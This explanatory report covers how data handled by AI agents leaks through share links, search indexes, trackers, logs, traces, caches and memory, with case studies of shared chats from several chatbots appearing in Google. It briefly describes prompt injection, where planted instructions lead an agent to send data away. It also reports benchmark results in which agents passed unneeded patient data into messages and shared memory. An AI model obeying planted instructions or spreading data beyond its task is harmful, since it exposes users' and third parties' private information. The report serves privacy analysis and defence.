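# How data handled by AI agents leaks through share links, search indexes, logs, caches and memory

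## What an AI agent leaves behind after a task

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user by combining a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, with tools such as file readers, web search and code execution. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, describes a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, picks an action, looks at the result, and repeats until it has finished. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that people check on the system far less often than it acts, which would exclude an ordinary chatbot with an upload button. The wider definition is more useful for privacy, because a chatbot that reads files, searches or remembers earlier conversations leaves the same kinds of material behind.

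An AI agent leaves a lot of data behind after a task. The product saves the session so the user can return to it, developers keep records to find faults, and servers keep temporary copies to save time. Most users see little besides the chat window. Secondary leakage is the exposure of data through a feature that stores, shares or records the agent's work, rather than through the answer or action the user asked for.

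In an invented example, a data manager at a drug company gives an agent a confidential file from a clinical trial, Trial 214, with one row per patient listing age, hospital, dose and side effects. The manager asks for a one-page summary and a dashboard for the next day's meeting, and the agent does both jobs well. It would be secondary leakage if a stranger read about those patients a month later on a page that the product hosted or in a log that a supplier kept.

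### Other ways for data to get out

Language models memorise some of their training data and can recite it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers extracted large amounts of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it repeatedly with different opening words. The manager's data is in ordinary storage instead, so the stranger can read it without prompting a model. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) also distinguishes these two kinds of leak in a list of privacy incidents. A model that recites training data acts as a data store, whereas in leaks of whole chats it is "not directly involved". Mireshghallah and Li also sorted 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection of chats, though cryptography is little help when a page's settings let strangers open it.

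Secondary leakage also differs from a break-in because it can happen when every component works as its makers intended. A share link opens for anyone who has it, and a log stores what the developers configured it to store. In a break-in, an attacker may steal a password, exploit a bug, or plant instructions in a document so that an agent reading it sends data away, a trick known as prompt injection. An attacker who gets into a monitoring account can read whatever the logs hold, so logging more data than necessary makes the theft worse.

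The agent may also reveal data to the wrong person. Suppose a colleague from marketing asks the same agent how the trial is going, and the reply describes a patient with liver failure. Lahjouji and Colaco call this direct output leakage, and filters on a model's answers are meant to catch it. Such filters would find no leak in the manager's own session, because the manager was allowed to see the answer.

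*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a test of privacy in multi-agent systems, separates the exposure and leakage of data from the harm that may follow. When the agent in our example reads the patient rows to chart them, that is internal exposure, which the task requires. When it writes the same rows into a log that doesn't need them, that is effective leakage. Real harm starts when someone without permission reads or exploits the log. The tests measure leakage as a stand-in for possible harm, so their rates will overstate how often people are harmed.

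### The copies from one task

The fullest copy of the manager's session is the transcript, the stored record of what passed between user and agent. Besides the chat, it may also hold tool results, which are what the agent got back when it opened a file or ran some code. The patient rows can therefore be in the transcript even if no reply quoted them. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, keeps transcripts on the user's own disk. Anthropic states that they include anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents and command output, as unencrypted text.

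The product also gives the session a title, which the model usually writes, such as "Liver toxicity in Trial 214, interim data". The title can reveal what the data is about even if the manager's file had an uninformative name like export_v3.csv.

The dashboard is an artifact, a document, app or page that the agent makes and the product stores separately from the conversation. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* describes artifacts as "anything Claude makes for you that you'd put in front of someone", and Claude saves each one to a separate tab. ChatGPT has a comparable feature called Sites, and OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* includes turning a data export into a business dashboard among its examples. OpenAI forbids protected health information on Sites, so the manager would have to remove it from the file first or break the terms. To make a dashboard's filters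 work, an agent may well put every patient row into the page's code, even if the charts show only averages. According to OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites*, a Site may also include its own files, storage and logs.

While the manager works, the browser's address bar shows a permalink, the fixed web address of that conversation. Normally, only someone with the manager's login can use it to open the conversation. This login requirement is an access control, a check on who is requesting a page before it appears. But an address can itself reveal information. For example, the default address of a ChatGPT Site can include the Site's name and the name of the workspace, the company account that the Site belongs to.

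If the manager wants a colleague's opinion, clicking "Share" creates a share link that opens a share page. On a personal ChatGPT account, anyone who has the link can read that page, which can include supported images and uploaded files as well as text, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Crawlers, the programs that follow links and fetch pages for search engines, may find such a page. The search engine may then add it to its index, the database from which it draws results. Shared chats have already appeared in search results.

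Web products also record what their visitors do. A tracker is analytics or advertising code from another company that runs inside the page. When the manager opens the dashboard, the tracker can send that company an analytics event containing the page's address and title, the browser used and the time. Even if the event contains no trial data, it may mention liver toxicity if the page title does.

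The software behind the page keeps logs, which are records of requests, errors and events. A log entry might note only that a user uploaded a file at 14:02. A trace is a much more detailed log that follows one agent run step by step. Developers often send traces to an outside monitoring service such as Sentry. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, its agent integrations collect prompts, system instructions, model responses, and the inputs and results of tool calls by default. For Trial 214, this could include the whole file. A developer who wants only metadata, such as model names and running times, has to turn off collection of the rest.

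A cache is a temporary copy of data or computed results that lets a system respond faster the next time it needs them. One cache might hold the finished share page on a server close to its readers. Another might hold the model's processed version of the trial file, so that the model can answer a follow-up question without processing the whole file again.

Long-term memory is information an agent keeps from one session to use in later ones, often by default. Here the agent might save a line such as "manages data for Trial 214; interim report due in March". According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude remembers project details and ongoing work but leaves out sensitive subjects such as the user's health unless the user opts in. That rule does not make clear whether a side effect in someone else's trial data would count as health or as work.

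### Who can read each copy, and for how long

A saved chat generally lasts until its owner deletes it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* both give 30 days after deletion as the normal limit for clearing it from the company's systems. The other copies follow different rules, and several have no general time limit because each operator sets its own.

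| Copy | Who can read it | How long it may last | Can the manager see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The manager, the provider and, on a work account, possibly administrators | Until deletion, then normally up to 30 days (OpenAI, Anthropic) | The chat, yes; tool results often only in part |
| Generated title | Anyone who sees the chat list, the share page or a data export | As long as the chat, and longer wherever it has spread | Yes |
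| Artifact | The manager at first, then whatever audience the manager picks; workspace administrators may have access to a Site (OpenAI) | Until someone deletes it | Yes |
| Permalink | The address: anyone who receives it. The page: normally only the logged-in owner | As long as the chat; browser histories and logs may keep the address longer | Yes |
| Share page | Anyone with the link on a personal account; members of the same workspace on a company one (OpenAI) | Until deletion, with no expiry date to set | Yes, in a list in the settings |
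| Analytics event | The product's operator and the analytics company | Whatever those two have set | Rarely |
| Log or trace | The agent's developers and their monitoring service | Whatever the developers and the service have set | Not usually |
| Cache entry | Normally only software | Often minutes or hours, sometimes much longer | No |
| Memory entry | The manager, and the agent in later sessions | Until someone removes it, even after the chat has gone (Anthropic) | Mostly |

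The 30-day figure has large exceptions. If a consumer lets Anthropic train models on their chats, the company can keep those chats in de-identified form for up to five years. If an automated system flags a session as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it keeps the associated data for five years. Mireshghallah and Li gave that last figure as ten years in 2025, so all these figures need to be rechecked before anyone relies on them.

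Deleting one copy of the data may also leave another in place. OpenAI notes that a file the user has saved separately in ChatGPT remains after the chat that used it is deleted. The manager could therefore delete the conversation about Trial 214 and leave the trial file on the server.

How long a record lasts depends on who holds it. If the drug company had bought its agent from a small software firm that uses Claude through Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to send text to the model, Anthropic would normally delete the inputs and outputs from its own systems within 30 days. The firm and its monitoring service would decide how long to keep their traces. Cached data can also last for weeks. Claude Code keeps plain-text transcripts on the user's disk, which Anthropic calls "local caching", for 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

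Even when users can view what an agent has stored, they may not see all of it. ChatGPT can display a summary of what it remembers about a user, but OpenAI cautions that the summary may not include every detail or source that the memory feature can draw on.

### Why agents enlarge an old web problem

Websites kept logs, caches and unlisted pages long before language models existed, and people were already careless with links. Agents leave more data in those places, and that data is easier to understand.

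An agent's transcript can contain more than the user supplied, partly because the agent can reach many sources. A single run may draw on databases, private document collections, files, outside services and the agent's own memory, and Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any one task requires. An agent with access to the manager's email might fetch the trial protocol and a letter from the safety board to write a better summary. The transcript would then contain three confidential documents, although the manager uploaded only one. Files increase the exposure more than databases do, because a file usually has no access rules of its own, so an agent that can open it can read all of it.

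In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco focus mostly on the agent's working steps. Before an agent answers, it has written queries, retrieved rows, passed text to tools and made notes for itself, and each of these can carry sensitive data. With a simple question-and-answer interface to a database, the user could read the one query it ran. A more autonomous agent writes its own queries and retrieves more data than it returns, and no human inspects each action. The survey lists logging systems among the places where someone could then read data that never appeared in the answer. They conclude that data can leak at any step of a run, so checking only the final answer is not enough. Redacting all sensitive data can prevent the agent from doing its task. For example, an agent that strips doses from the Trial 214 rows cannot chart side effects by dose.

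The titles and summaries an agent writes make leaked data easier to understand and find, a problem the survey does not discuss at length. Someone who came across a spreadsheet with coded column names would learn little from it, but could find out from the agent's one-page summary what the drug is, what went wrong and in how many patients. Because the summary is in plain language, search engines can also match it to queries.

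*Agents That Know Too Much* maps where data can leak but does not measure how often it does, and it relies on many preprints that its authors treat as provisional. In one healthcare workflow audited by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record. The researchers then measured how often leaks occurred in 1,000 test scenarios on five models of the 2024 generation. When several agents shared the work, sensitive data leaked into final answers in 27.2% of cases, into the agents' shared memory in 46.7%, and into the messages between them in 68.8%. By their strict standard, any sensitive field that the task did not need counts as a leak, even if no outsider could see it. Their software can also record what reaches logs and stored artifacts, but the large-scale results do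 not include rates for either.

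## How share links give access to conversations and files

A service creates a share page because someone asks for it, unlike a log or a cache entry. When the manager of Trial 214 clicks "Share", the service typically makes a snapshot, a copy of the conversation at that moment that is separate from the live chat. It then generates an identifier, usually a long random string, and stores the snapshot under it. The share link is a web address containing that identifier.

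When a colleague clicks the link, the browser sends the address to the service's server, which looks up the string. If the server finds a snapshot and the manager hasn't turned sharing off, it returns the page. The server makes no further check for a public link, so a stranger who sends the same string gets the same page.

### Secret addresses and access control

A public link has no access control, so a conversation shared through one stays private only while the address is secret. According to its *Enterprise Security Hub Settings*, the AI search service Perplexity offers business customers both public links, which anyone can open, and organisational links, which open only after the service verifies that the visitor belongs to the company. Outsiders who try an organisational link get a "404 Not Found" error, the usual response for a page that doesn't exist.

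Claude now has a similar check for personal users. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* describes email invitations as the default way to share a chat. The colleague has to sign in with the email address that the manager invited, so a forwarded link won't open for anyone else. The colleague could still copy the text or take a screenshot. The manager can later remove one reader without affecting the others. Readers of a public link all use the same URL, so the manager can only revoke access for all of them at once.

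Share links can expose even encrypted chats. DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai* says that even the company cannot read shared chats, but anyone with the link can view and save them. The links expire after 30 days, which limits how long a leaked link can be used.

### The arithmetic of guessing

A secret address protects a page only if people can't guess it. If a service has S possible identifiers and N of them lead to a live page, one random guess succeeds with probability N/S, so an attacker needs about S/N guesses to find each page.

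A common format for random identifiers is the version-4 UUID. It has 128 bits, of which six are fixed and 122 are random, so there are 2¹²², or about 5.3 × 10³⁶, possibilities. If a service has a billion live links, one guess succeeds with a probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁸. An attacker making a billion guesses every second would take about 170 billion years on average to find a link. This assumes that the identifiers are random. Identifiers of the same length could be easy to guess if the service derived them from a counter or the time of day.

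Each character in a six-character code of upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits has 62 options, so there are 62⁶, or about 57 billion, possible codes. If a billion links were live, about one guess in 57 would succeed.

Cloud storage services once used share links with codes short enough to guess. Georgiev and Shmatikov (2016), in *Gone in Six Characters*, examined bit.ly, a link-shortening service that Microsoft's OneDrive used for sharing files. They tried 100 million random six-character codes and found that 42% were in use, so an attacker needed about two guesses to find a working link. They calculated that ten-character codes would have required 35 million guesses. Scanning every bit.ly code would have cost about $36,700 in rented computing time.

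Fewer than 20,000 of those 42 million hits led to OneDrive files or folders, but each could expose much more than the owner had sent. The full OneDrive address contained an account number and sometimes a key. The researchers could rearrange these to list other files the owner had shared under the same key or without one. Starting from 2,130 working links, they found 227,276 publicly accessible files. For ethical reasons, they looked only at file and folder names, so they could not measure how sensitive the contents were. About 7% of the accounts they found had a folder that strangers could write to.

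Google Maps had the same weakness. Its short links used five-character codes and revealed directions between people's homes and places such as clinics. Within a week of hearing from the researchers, Google moved to codes of 11 or 12 characters. Microsoft told the researchers that sharing by short link "appears by design". It removed the option in March 2016 but said their analysis had played no role. Existing short links could still be scanned when the paper came out.

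### How long addresses get out

Shared Claude chats appeared in Google's search results in the summer of 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its links are "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". The company is right that the links are not guessable, but sending a link to one person already counts as sharing, and the sender can't control what that person does with it.

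Varonis' *When AI Assistant Share Links Become Public Exposure* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells data security products, goes further and calls the randomness irrelevant, because crawlers fetch addresses they find rather than guessing them. That seems too strong, given what happened with short links, but a long identifier doesn't protect an address that someone has already shared.

Some of the best evidence that people pass on share links in large numbers comes from *ShareChat*, a dataset of real conversations that Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built for research on chatbots. They searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, for addresses that matched the share-link patterns of five services. They collected 142,808 conversations, 102,740 of them from ChatGPT, without guessing any identifiers. They also noticed that people often post such links on X, Reddit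 and Discord. The dataset can't show how often a link spreads against its owner's wishes, because many of those people presumably meant to publish their chats and nobody knows how many links stayed private.

A link can also spread without anyone posting it:

- A colleague forwards it, perhaps in a long email thread whose later readers the manager has never met.
- A messaging app fetches the page to draw a preview card, so the address reaches the app's servers and everyone in the channel may see the title.
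- A browser stores the address in its history, which other users of the computer may be able to open and which may sync to other devices.
- Third-party scripts read the address from the page. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, found that 15 of 20 popular chatbots sent a chat's address or identifier to outside companies.

The service itself may publish the link. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had automatically put users' share links on its website, where search engines could find them.

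### Grok's preview images

Preview cards get their contents from Open Graph metadata, lines in a page's code that readers don't normally see. These lines give the title, a picture and a text description of the picture. A website could fill them with its logo and a generic sentence.

Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish research institute, found that Grok's link previews used a screenshot of the chat as the picture and included message text word for word in the description. In the institute's *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), one of the researchers adds that TikTok's tracker collected this text. Any other software that fetched the page to create a link preview could have received it too.

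The screenshot was a second public copy of the chat, with its own address that anyone could work out from the share link and open without logging in. xAI (2025) explains how to revoke a share link but doesn't mention preview images, so users can't tell from those instructions whether revoking the link also removes the screenshot.

### Who can open a permalink

Anyone who has a chat's permalink can read the chat, even if the user never clicked "Share", unless the link opens only for its logged-in owner. A tracker or colleague who obtains an owner-only link can't use it to read the chat, but a tracker can still use the identifier in the link to connect its records of the same conversation.

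The IMDEA researchers compared four services in May 2026 and described their findings as preliminary. Their comparison shows no difference in default access between free and paid accounts.

| Service | Permalink of a chat without an account | Permalink of a chat on a free or paid account | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Opens only for its owner | Opens only for its owner | Share the chat |
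| Claude | No chats without an account | Opens only for its owner | Share the chat |
| Grok | Opens for anyone with the address | Opens for anyone with the address | Restrict access, but only with an account |
| Perplexity | Opens for anyone with the address | Opens only for its owner | Open the chat to named people or to everyone |

On Grok, restricting access did not necessarily disable a link that the user had already shared. The user also had to revoke access for that chat. On Perplexity, a chat kept the same address when it was made public, so any copy of that address already saved in a browser history or a tracker's records would start working.

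The companies' help pages only partly show whether these defaults still hold. Perplexity's *What is a Thread?* states that a signed-in user's chats are private unless the user shares them. It also states that chats made without signing in stay "visible for 14 days", but not to whom. This is compatible with what the researchers found. Anthropic describes Claude chats as private by default, and OpenAI's page on sharing covers share links, not permalinks.

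It is unclear whether a Grok chat stays closed until the user clicks "Share." xAI tells users on its page that they control what they share and can click "Share" to create a public link, which suggests that it does, but the IMDEA finding contradicts this. The page dates from May 2025, a year before the researchers published, so it can't show whether xAI has changed anything since. The researchers wrote that they had notified xAI and received no reply.

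### What a shared page includes

A share link from a personal ChatGPT account shows the conversation as it was when the user created the link. Later messages appear only if the user clicks "Update link". The user can also share a single reply. OpenAI's instructions for company workspaces conflict. The general help page warns that a workspace link can include messages added after sharing, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* says that later messages are not added automatically. Until OpenAI resolves the conflict, it would be safer for the manager to start a new chat before discussing anything that the link's readers shouldn't see.

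Claude's public links also show the chat as it stood when the user shared it. According to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, the snapshot includes all earlier messages and any artifacts. It leaves out attached files and the raw data that Claude retrieved from connected services.

This keeps the manager's original file off the share page, but not necessarily the patients' data. Any rows Claude quoted in a reply are part of the conversation, so they go into the snapshot. The dashboard is an artifact, so it is included too, along with any patient rows in its code. Similarly, Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* explains that if Claude has used someone's linked financial accounts, figures from them can appear in the shared messages and charts.

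Share links for other agents show more of the agent's work. Amp's *Thread Sharing* explains that conversations with the coding agent Amp, called threads, contain "all your messages, context, and tool calls". Anyone on the internet with the link can view an "unlisted" thread. Amp's makers recommend adding thread links to code reviews so that reviewers can see how a change was made. A developer who adds a link to an unlisted thread may also be sharing whatever the agent read while working on the change.

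A snapshot is a separate copy, so deleting or changing something in the original chat may not affect the snapshot. The French AI company Mistral describes a shared conversation in its assistant Le Chat as a clone independent of the original. According to its help page, users cannot currently revoke access to a shared chat.

### Why a chat and its artifact can have separate links

An artifact can have its own link and its own list of readers. In Claude, the manager could share the conversation and then share the dashboard from its own menu, which would create two links. Setting the conversation to private disables the first link, but Anthropic's *Share artifacts* gives separate steps for closing the second. On Claude's personal paid plans, switching the artifact to "Only you" doesn't remove people the owner invited by email, so the owner has to remove them one by one.

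The two links can also give access to different things. On Claude's company plans, sharing an older type of artifact made in a chat also lets viewers open that chat's attachments and files. The manager may have read that public chat links leave out attachments, and so may not expect a dashboard link to give access to the trial file.

An artifact link may also show work that the agent did after the user shared the link. Claude Code can republish a page at the same address while a long task runs, and Anthropic notes that anyone with the page open sees the update in place. The owner can choose to show viewers a particular version instead.

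ChatGPT similarly has separate share links for chats and scheduled tasks, which are instructions that the agent carries out at set times. A shared task link shows the task's title, full instructions and schedule. If the manager deletes the task's conversation, ChatGPT pauses the task and removes the conversation's share link, but the task's own link keeps working. A task called "Check Trial 214 for new liver cases" would remain readable until the manager deleted that link too.

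## How shared conversations end up in search engines

A search engine can find a share link once someone has published it. Suppose one of the Trial 214 manager's colleagues has a question about the statistics and pastes the share link into a public forum. A search engine can then fetch the linked page and add it to its index.

### Discovery, crawling and indexing

Discovery is the point at which a search engine first finds an address. According to Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’*, a technology blogger's comment on the case discussed below, this usually happens in one of two ways. The site's owner submits the address, often in a sitemap (a file that lists a site's pages), or a page already in the index links to it. In the example, the search engine finds the link when it next checks the forum.

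Next, the crawler checks the website's robots.txt file, in which the owner lists addresses that crawlers shouldn't fetch. If the file doesn't rule out the share page, the crawler requests it from the server much as a browser would. The server sends back the page along with headers, which are lines of technical information that browsers don't display.

During indexing, the search engine analyses the page and stores the page's words together with its address. A search for "Trial 214 liver toxicity" could then bring up the conversation for someone who has never seen the forum.

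A search engine can also list a page without crawling it. Google doesn't fetch pages that robots.txt forbids, but it may still list their addresses if it finds them on other sites. The listing may include anchor text, the clickable words of a link, according to Google's guide for site owners, which a contributor quotes in the support-forum thread *Google changed how they process robots.txt in Discourse?*. If the colleague's forum post linked the words "Trial 214 liver data" to the chat, those words could appear in Google's results even though Google had never opened the chat. Anyone who clicked the result would see the whole page, because robots.txt applies only to crawlers.

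### Why a robots.txt block can defeat noindex

A site can use robots.txt to keep crawlers from fetching a page and noindex to keep search engines from listing it. Noindex goes in the page's code or in an X-Robots-Tag header. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, Google drops the page from its results entirely once its crawler reads the instruction, even if other sites link to the page. But the crawler has to fetch the page to read the instruction, so noindex has no effect if robots.txt blocks the page.

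| robots.txt | noindex on the page | What Google can do if another site links to the page |
|---|---|---|
| Allows crawling | No | Fetch the page and list it with its text |
| Allows crawling | Yes | Fetch the page, read the instruction and leave the page out |
| Blocks crawling | No | List the address, perhaps with anchor text, without fetching the page |
| Blocks crawling | Yes | The same, because the crawler never reads the instruction |

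A company that wants to keep its share pages out of Google therefore has to let Google's crawler read them. This is easy to get wrong, because using both controls looks safer than using one.

If an owner blocks a page in robots.txt after Google has indexed it, the page can stay in the search results, and Google won't read any noindex instruction added at the same time. Google warns that even without a block, its crawler may take months to revisit an unimportant page. Owners who need a faster update can request a new crawl or use a separate removal procedure.

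Both noindex and robots.txt also depend on the crawler's cooperation. Google notes that other search engines may interpret noindex differently, and crawlers can ignore robots.txt. Martin (2025) reported in the Forbes article *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* that some website owners have accused Anthropic's crawlers of ignoring robots.txt. Anthropic replied that it respected publishers. A login requirement is more reliable because a crawler without an account can't open the page.

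### The Claude exposure of July 2026

On the weekend of 25 and 26 July 2026, members of a Reddit forum about Claude noticed that anyone could list shared Claude chats with a site search, a query that limits results to one website or one part of it. Claude artifacts also appeared in Google. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT chats are showing up in Google Search* had described the same kind of search for ChatGPT a year earlier.

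Journalists who opened the search results found a lot of material that its owners almost certainly didn't want strangers to see. *A Whole Bunch of People's Claude Chats Are Publicly Accessible Online* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes what looked like a real patient's medical report, staff reviews, and documents with the names and phone numbers of primary school children. *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026) lists a therapy app, meeting notes and a dashboard apparently made to analyse medical billing.

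In *Claude chats and workspaces turn up on Google, revealing avoidable privacy flaw*, Ancell (2026) reports an exposure very close to the invented Trial 214, in which clinical trial records included patients' full names, ages, ethnicities, skin types and treatment dates. Ancell also saw a database that seemed to give the locations of apartments and their access codes. Reports of exposed Social Security numbers and API keys, which work like passwords for programs, are less certain. They came from social media, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions in *Think before you link* (2026) that some of the reports about sensitive data lack independent verification.

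Estimates of how many shared Claude chats appeared in search results ranged from about 200 to several thousand. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* gives at least 200, across more than two dozen pages of results. Belfiore (2026), in *Oups, vos discussions partagées sur Claude ont été indexées par Google*, gives several hundred but mentions that some forum users put the number in the thousands, as does The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines*. After the chats had disappeared from Google, WIRED ran the search on Bing and got "about 612 results".

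### What the crawl rules showed

Anthropic had tried to keep crawlers away from shared chats. WIRED found an archived copy of Anthropic's robots.txt file from September 2025 that already disallowed crawling of those pages.

Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* describes Matt Southern's check of Claude's website on 27 July 2026. The robots.txt file told all crawlers to stay away from the share pages. A live share page also returned an X-Robots-Tag header with the value "none", which Google treats as including noindex. The page returned the header even when Southern identified his request as coming from Google's crawler. Daniel Glover, an IT consultant, had reported the same combination the day before. Google's crawler couldn't read the header without disobeying robots.txt.

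This seems to conflict with WIRED's report that a sample of the exposed chats had no noindex tag. WIRED's reporters may have checked the pages' code while Southern checked the headers. The dates fit this explanation, because WIRED wrote that the tag was still missing after the chats had left Google's results, and Glover had already reported the header by then. But WIRED mentions both ways of giving the instruction and doesn't specify which it looked for, so it may have tested different pages or tested them at another time.

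Southern could not confirm that the header was in place before that weekend, or establish what Google received when it first found the addresses. Anthropic may have added the header only after the Reddit post. WIRED asked the company why the tag was missing and got no answer.

The missing noindex tag probably matters less than much of the coverage suggested, including The Decoder's, which attributed the exposure to it. If the robots.txt block was in place throughout, Google would not have seen a noindex tag unless Anthropic had also lifted the block.

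The header also can't be the reason the chats disappeared from Google so quickly. They were already gone when Southern ran his check, and the block was still keeping Google from reading the header. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic used Google's removal procedure, but this is inferred from the crawl rules, and Anthropic's published replies don't mention it. The Decoder reports that the chats stayed visible for longer on Bing and on Brave, a smaller search engine. WIRED warned that they could return to search results as long as the pages had no noindex tag. They could return to Google even with the tag, because the block would keep Google from reading it.

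### Why artifacts stayed in Google for longer

Claude's published artifacts have addresses in a different part of the website, and Southern found no rule for that part in robots.txt. Google could therefore fetch the artifacts, and could index their text unless the pages carried a noindex instruction. Southern did not check whether they did.

An artifact that Google can crawl is easier to find than a chat it can't. If the Trial 214 dashboard displayed a patient's name, someone searching for that name might find the dashboard. Google would have only the blocked chat's address and any words other people had used to link to it.

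Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* reports that artifacts still appeared on Google on the afternoon of 27 July, when the chats no longer did. These included business plans, diagrams of computer systems and documents on how to run a clinical trial. More than three weeks later, on 19 August, a site search by Mishcon de Reya still returned a list of artifacts. Anthropic may have been willing to leave published artifacts in search results, or it may have added a noindex instruction and Google had not yet revisited the pages.

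Anthropic warned people more clearly when they published artifacts than when they shared chats. Harrison Dupré compared the two dialogs and found that the artifact dialog warned that artifacts would be open to anyone on the internet and "potentially visible in search engine results". The chat dialog described a "public" link that "anyone with the link can view" and didn't mention search engines.

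Some owners clearly wanted an audience. Ancell found a flow chart on AI strategy with more than 2,000 views, and some people run websites that display other users' published artifacts. These websites also give crawlers many links to follow.

### The argument over who was responsible

Anthropic attributed the exposure to its users' choices and said it doesn't give search engines sitemaps or directories of chats. According to Southern, it also told TechCrunch that a share link appears in search results only if someone posts it where crawlers can reach it, and that links in private messages don't get indexed. This explanation is plausible, given how many share links Yan and colleagues found in a web archive.

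Anthropic gave the same explanation in September 2025, when Claude chats also appeared in Google, but one user's account casts doubt on it. Martin reports that Forbes contacted a user who was identifiable from one of those chats, and that this person denied posting it online. Someone who received the link could have posted it, so the denial doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, but it suggests that a link can become public without its owner knowing. For the 2026 case, Pixel Envy points out that WIRED's report didn't establish whether Anthropic or its users had caused the search engines to discover the links.

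Anthropic's reply also covers only how search engines found the links. Anthropic controlled the instructions its pages gave to search engines, regardless of who posted the links, and Southern notes that the reply did not address the conflict between those instructions.

Google said that site owners control indexing. Its spokesman Ned Adriance told WIRED that search engines don't decide which pages are public, that many of them had listed these chats, and that Google always respects site owners' instructions. A year earlier, MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* had reported much the same response from Google, which added that it can remove a page from its own results in limited circumstances but can't take it off the web.

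Google's documentation supports this reply, since it explains that a robots.txt block prevents crawlers from reading a page's noindex instruction. Still, an owner who blocks crawlers from a page could reasonably expect Google not to list it, and Google chooses to list such pages anyway.

The critics focused on the words "anyone with the link", which naturally suggest that a page is open to people who receive its address, not that a search engine might show the address to everybody. Ancell quotes Reddit users who called "link" and "not indexed" "two separate promises". One of them argued that any product with one-click public links should keep those pages out of search unless the user deliberately chooses otherwise. Others in the discussion blamed the users who had made the pages public. Mishcon de Reya recommends separate options for sharing a link privately and for publishing a page.

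The critics are right about the wording, but a better warning probably would not have been enough. People who published an artifact had to accept a notice that mentioned search engines, yet the medical billing dashboard and the business plans still appeared in Google. Claude's email invitations protect better because a crawler can't sign in with an invited account.

### How other AI chats became searchable

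Google had made a similar mistake with its chatbot, Bard, in September 2023. Willison (2023), in *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results*, explains that Bard's share pages did not set noindex correctly, so Google's crawlers collected some of them. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google used some of the chats as featured snippets, the highlighted answers above the ordinary results. Danny Sullivan, a Google Search spokesman, said Google had not intended this and was working on a block, according to The SEO Doctors (2023). His colleague John Mueller wrote that Google's "honest results policy" prevented the search team from helping the Bard team fix the problem.

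Shared ChatGPT chats became searchable in July 2025 because users who created a share link could tick a box to make the chat "discoverable". Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, recounts that OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear" when Fast Company reported that thousands of chats were in Google. OpenAI removed the box within days. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, said the feature had given people too many chances to share things by accident. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, agreed with the decision and thought the users' confusion was understandable.

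OpenAI kept the share links themselves, though some reports imply that it removed them. A researcher later gave journalists a much larger collection of chats. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* mentions a contract for a named business and a document that a user described as OpenAI's visitor confidentiality agreement.

xAI published Grok users' share links automatically, without giving them a box to tick. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reports that the chats included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. BBC News' *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* (2025) reports that the chats were exposed seemingly without users' knowledge, and two people contacted by Forbes did not know their chats were public.

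Meta's AI app went further and put shared chats on a public feed that other users could browse. Google also indexed chats from the feed. In June 2025, people noticed that users were posting very personal conversations, apparently without realising who would see them. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) blames those users for ignoring or misunderstanding a disclaimer. Willison praised the wording of the app's "Post to feed" button in August 2025, but could not rule out that Meta had recently rewritten it.

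The Claude exposure of September 2025 resembled the one in 2026. Anthropic was relying on robots.txt then too, and Martin pointed out at the time that this doesn't guarantee that a page stays out of search results. Forbes confirmed that users' uploaded files stayed private, but Claude had quoted parts of them in some chats.

Chats from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, also turned up in Google in July 2026, days before the second Claude case. In *Google indexing DeepSeek chats*, Okunytė (2026) reports that David Konitzny, a researcher at the company Peec AI, found them with a site search. The pages also showed when each conversation took place and how DeepSeek processed individual questions. Okunytė doesn't report how DeepSeek set robots.txt or noindex, so the technical cause is unknown.

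| Case | What the user did | Wording shown | Count, and who counted | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, September 2023 | Shared a chat by link | "Let anyone with the link see what you've selected" (Willison) | No total reported | Google blocked shared chats from its index |
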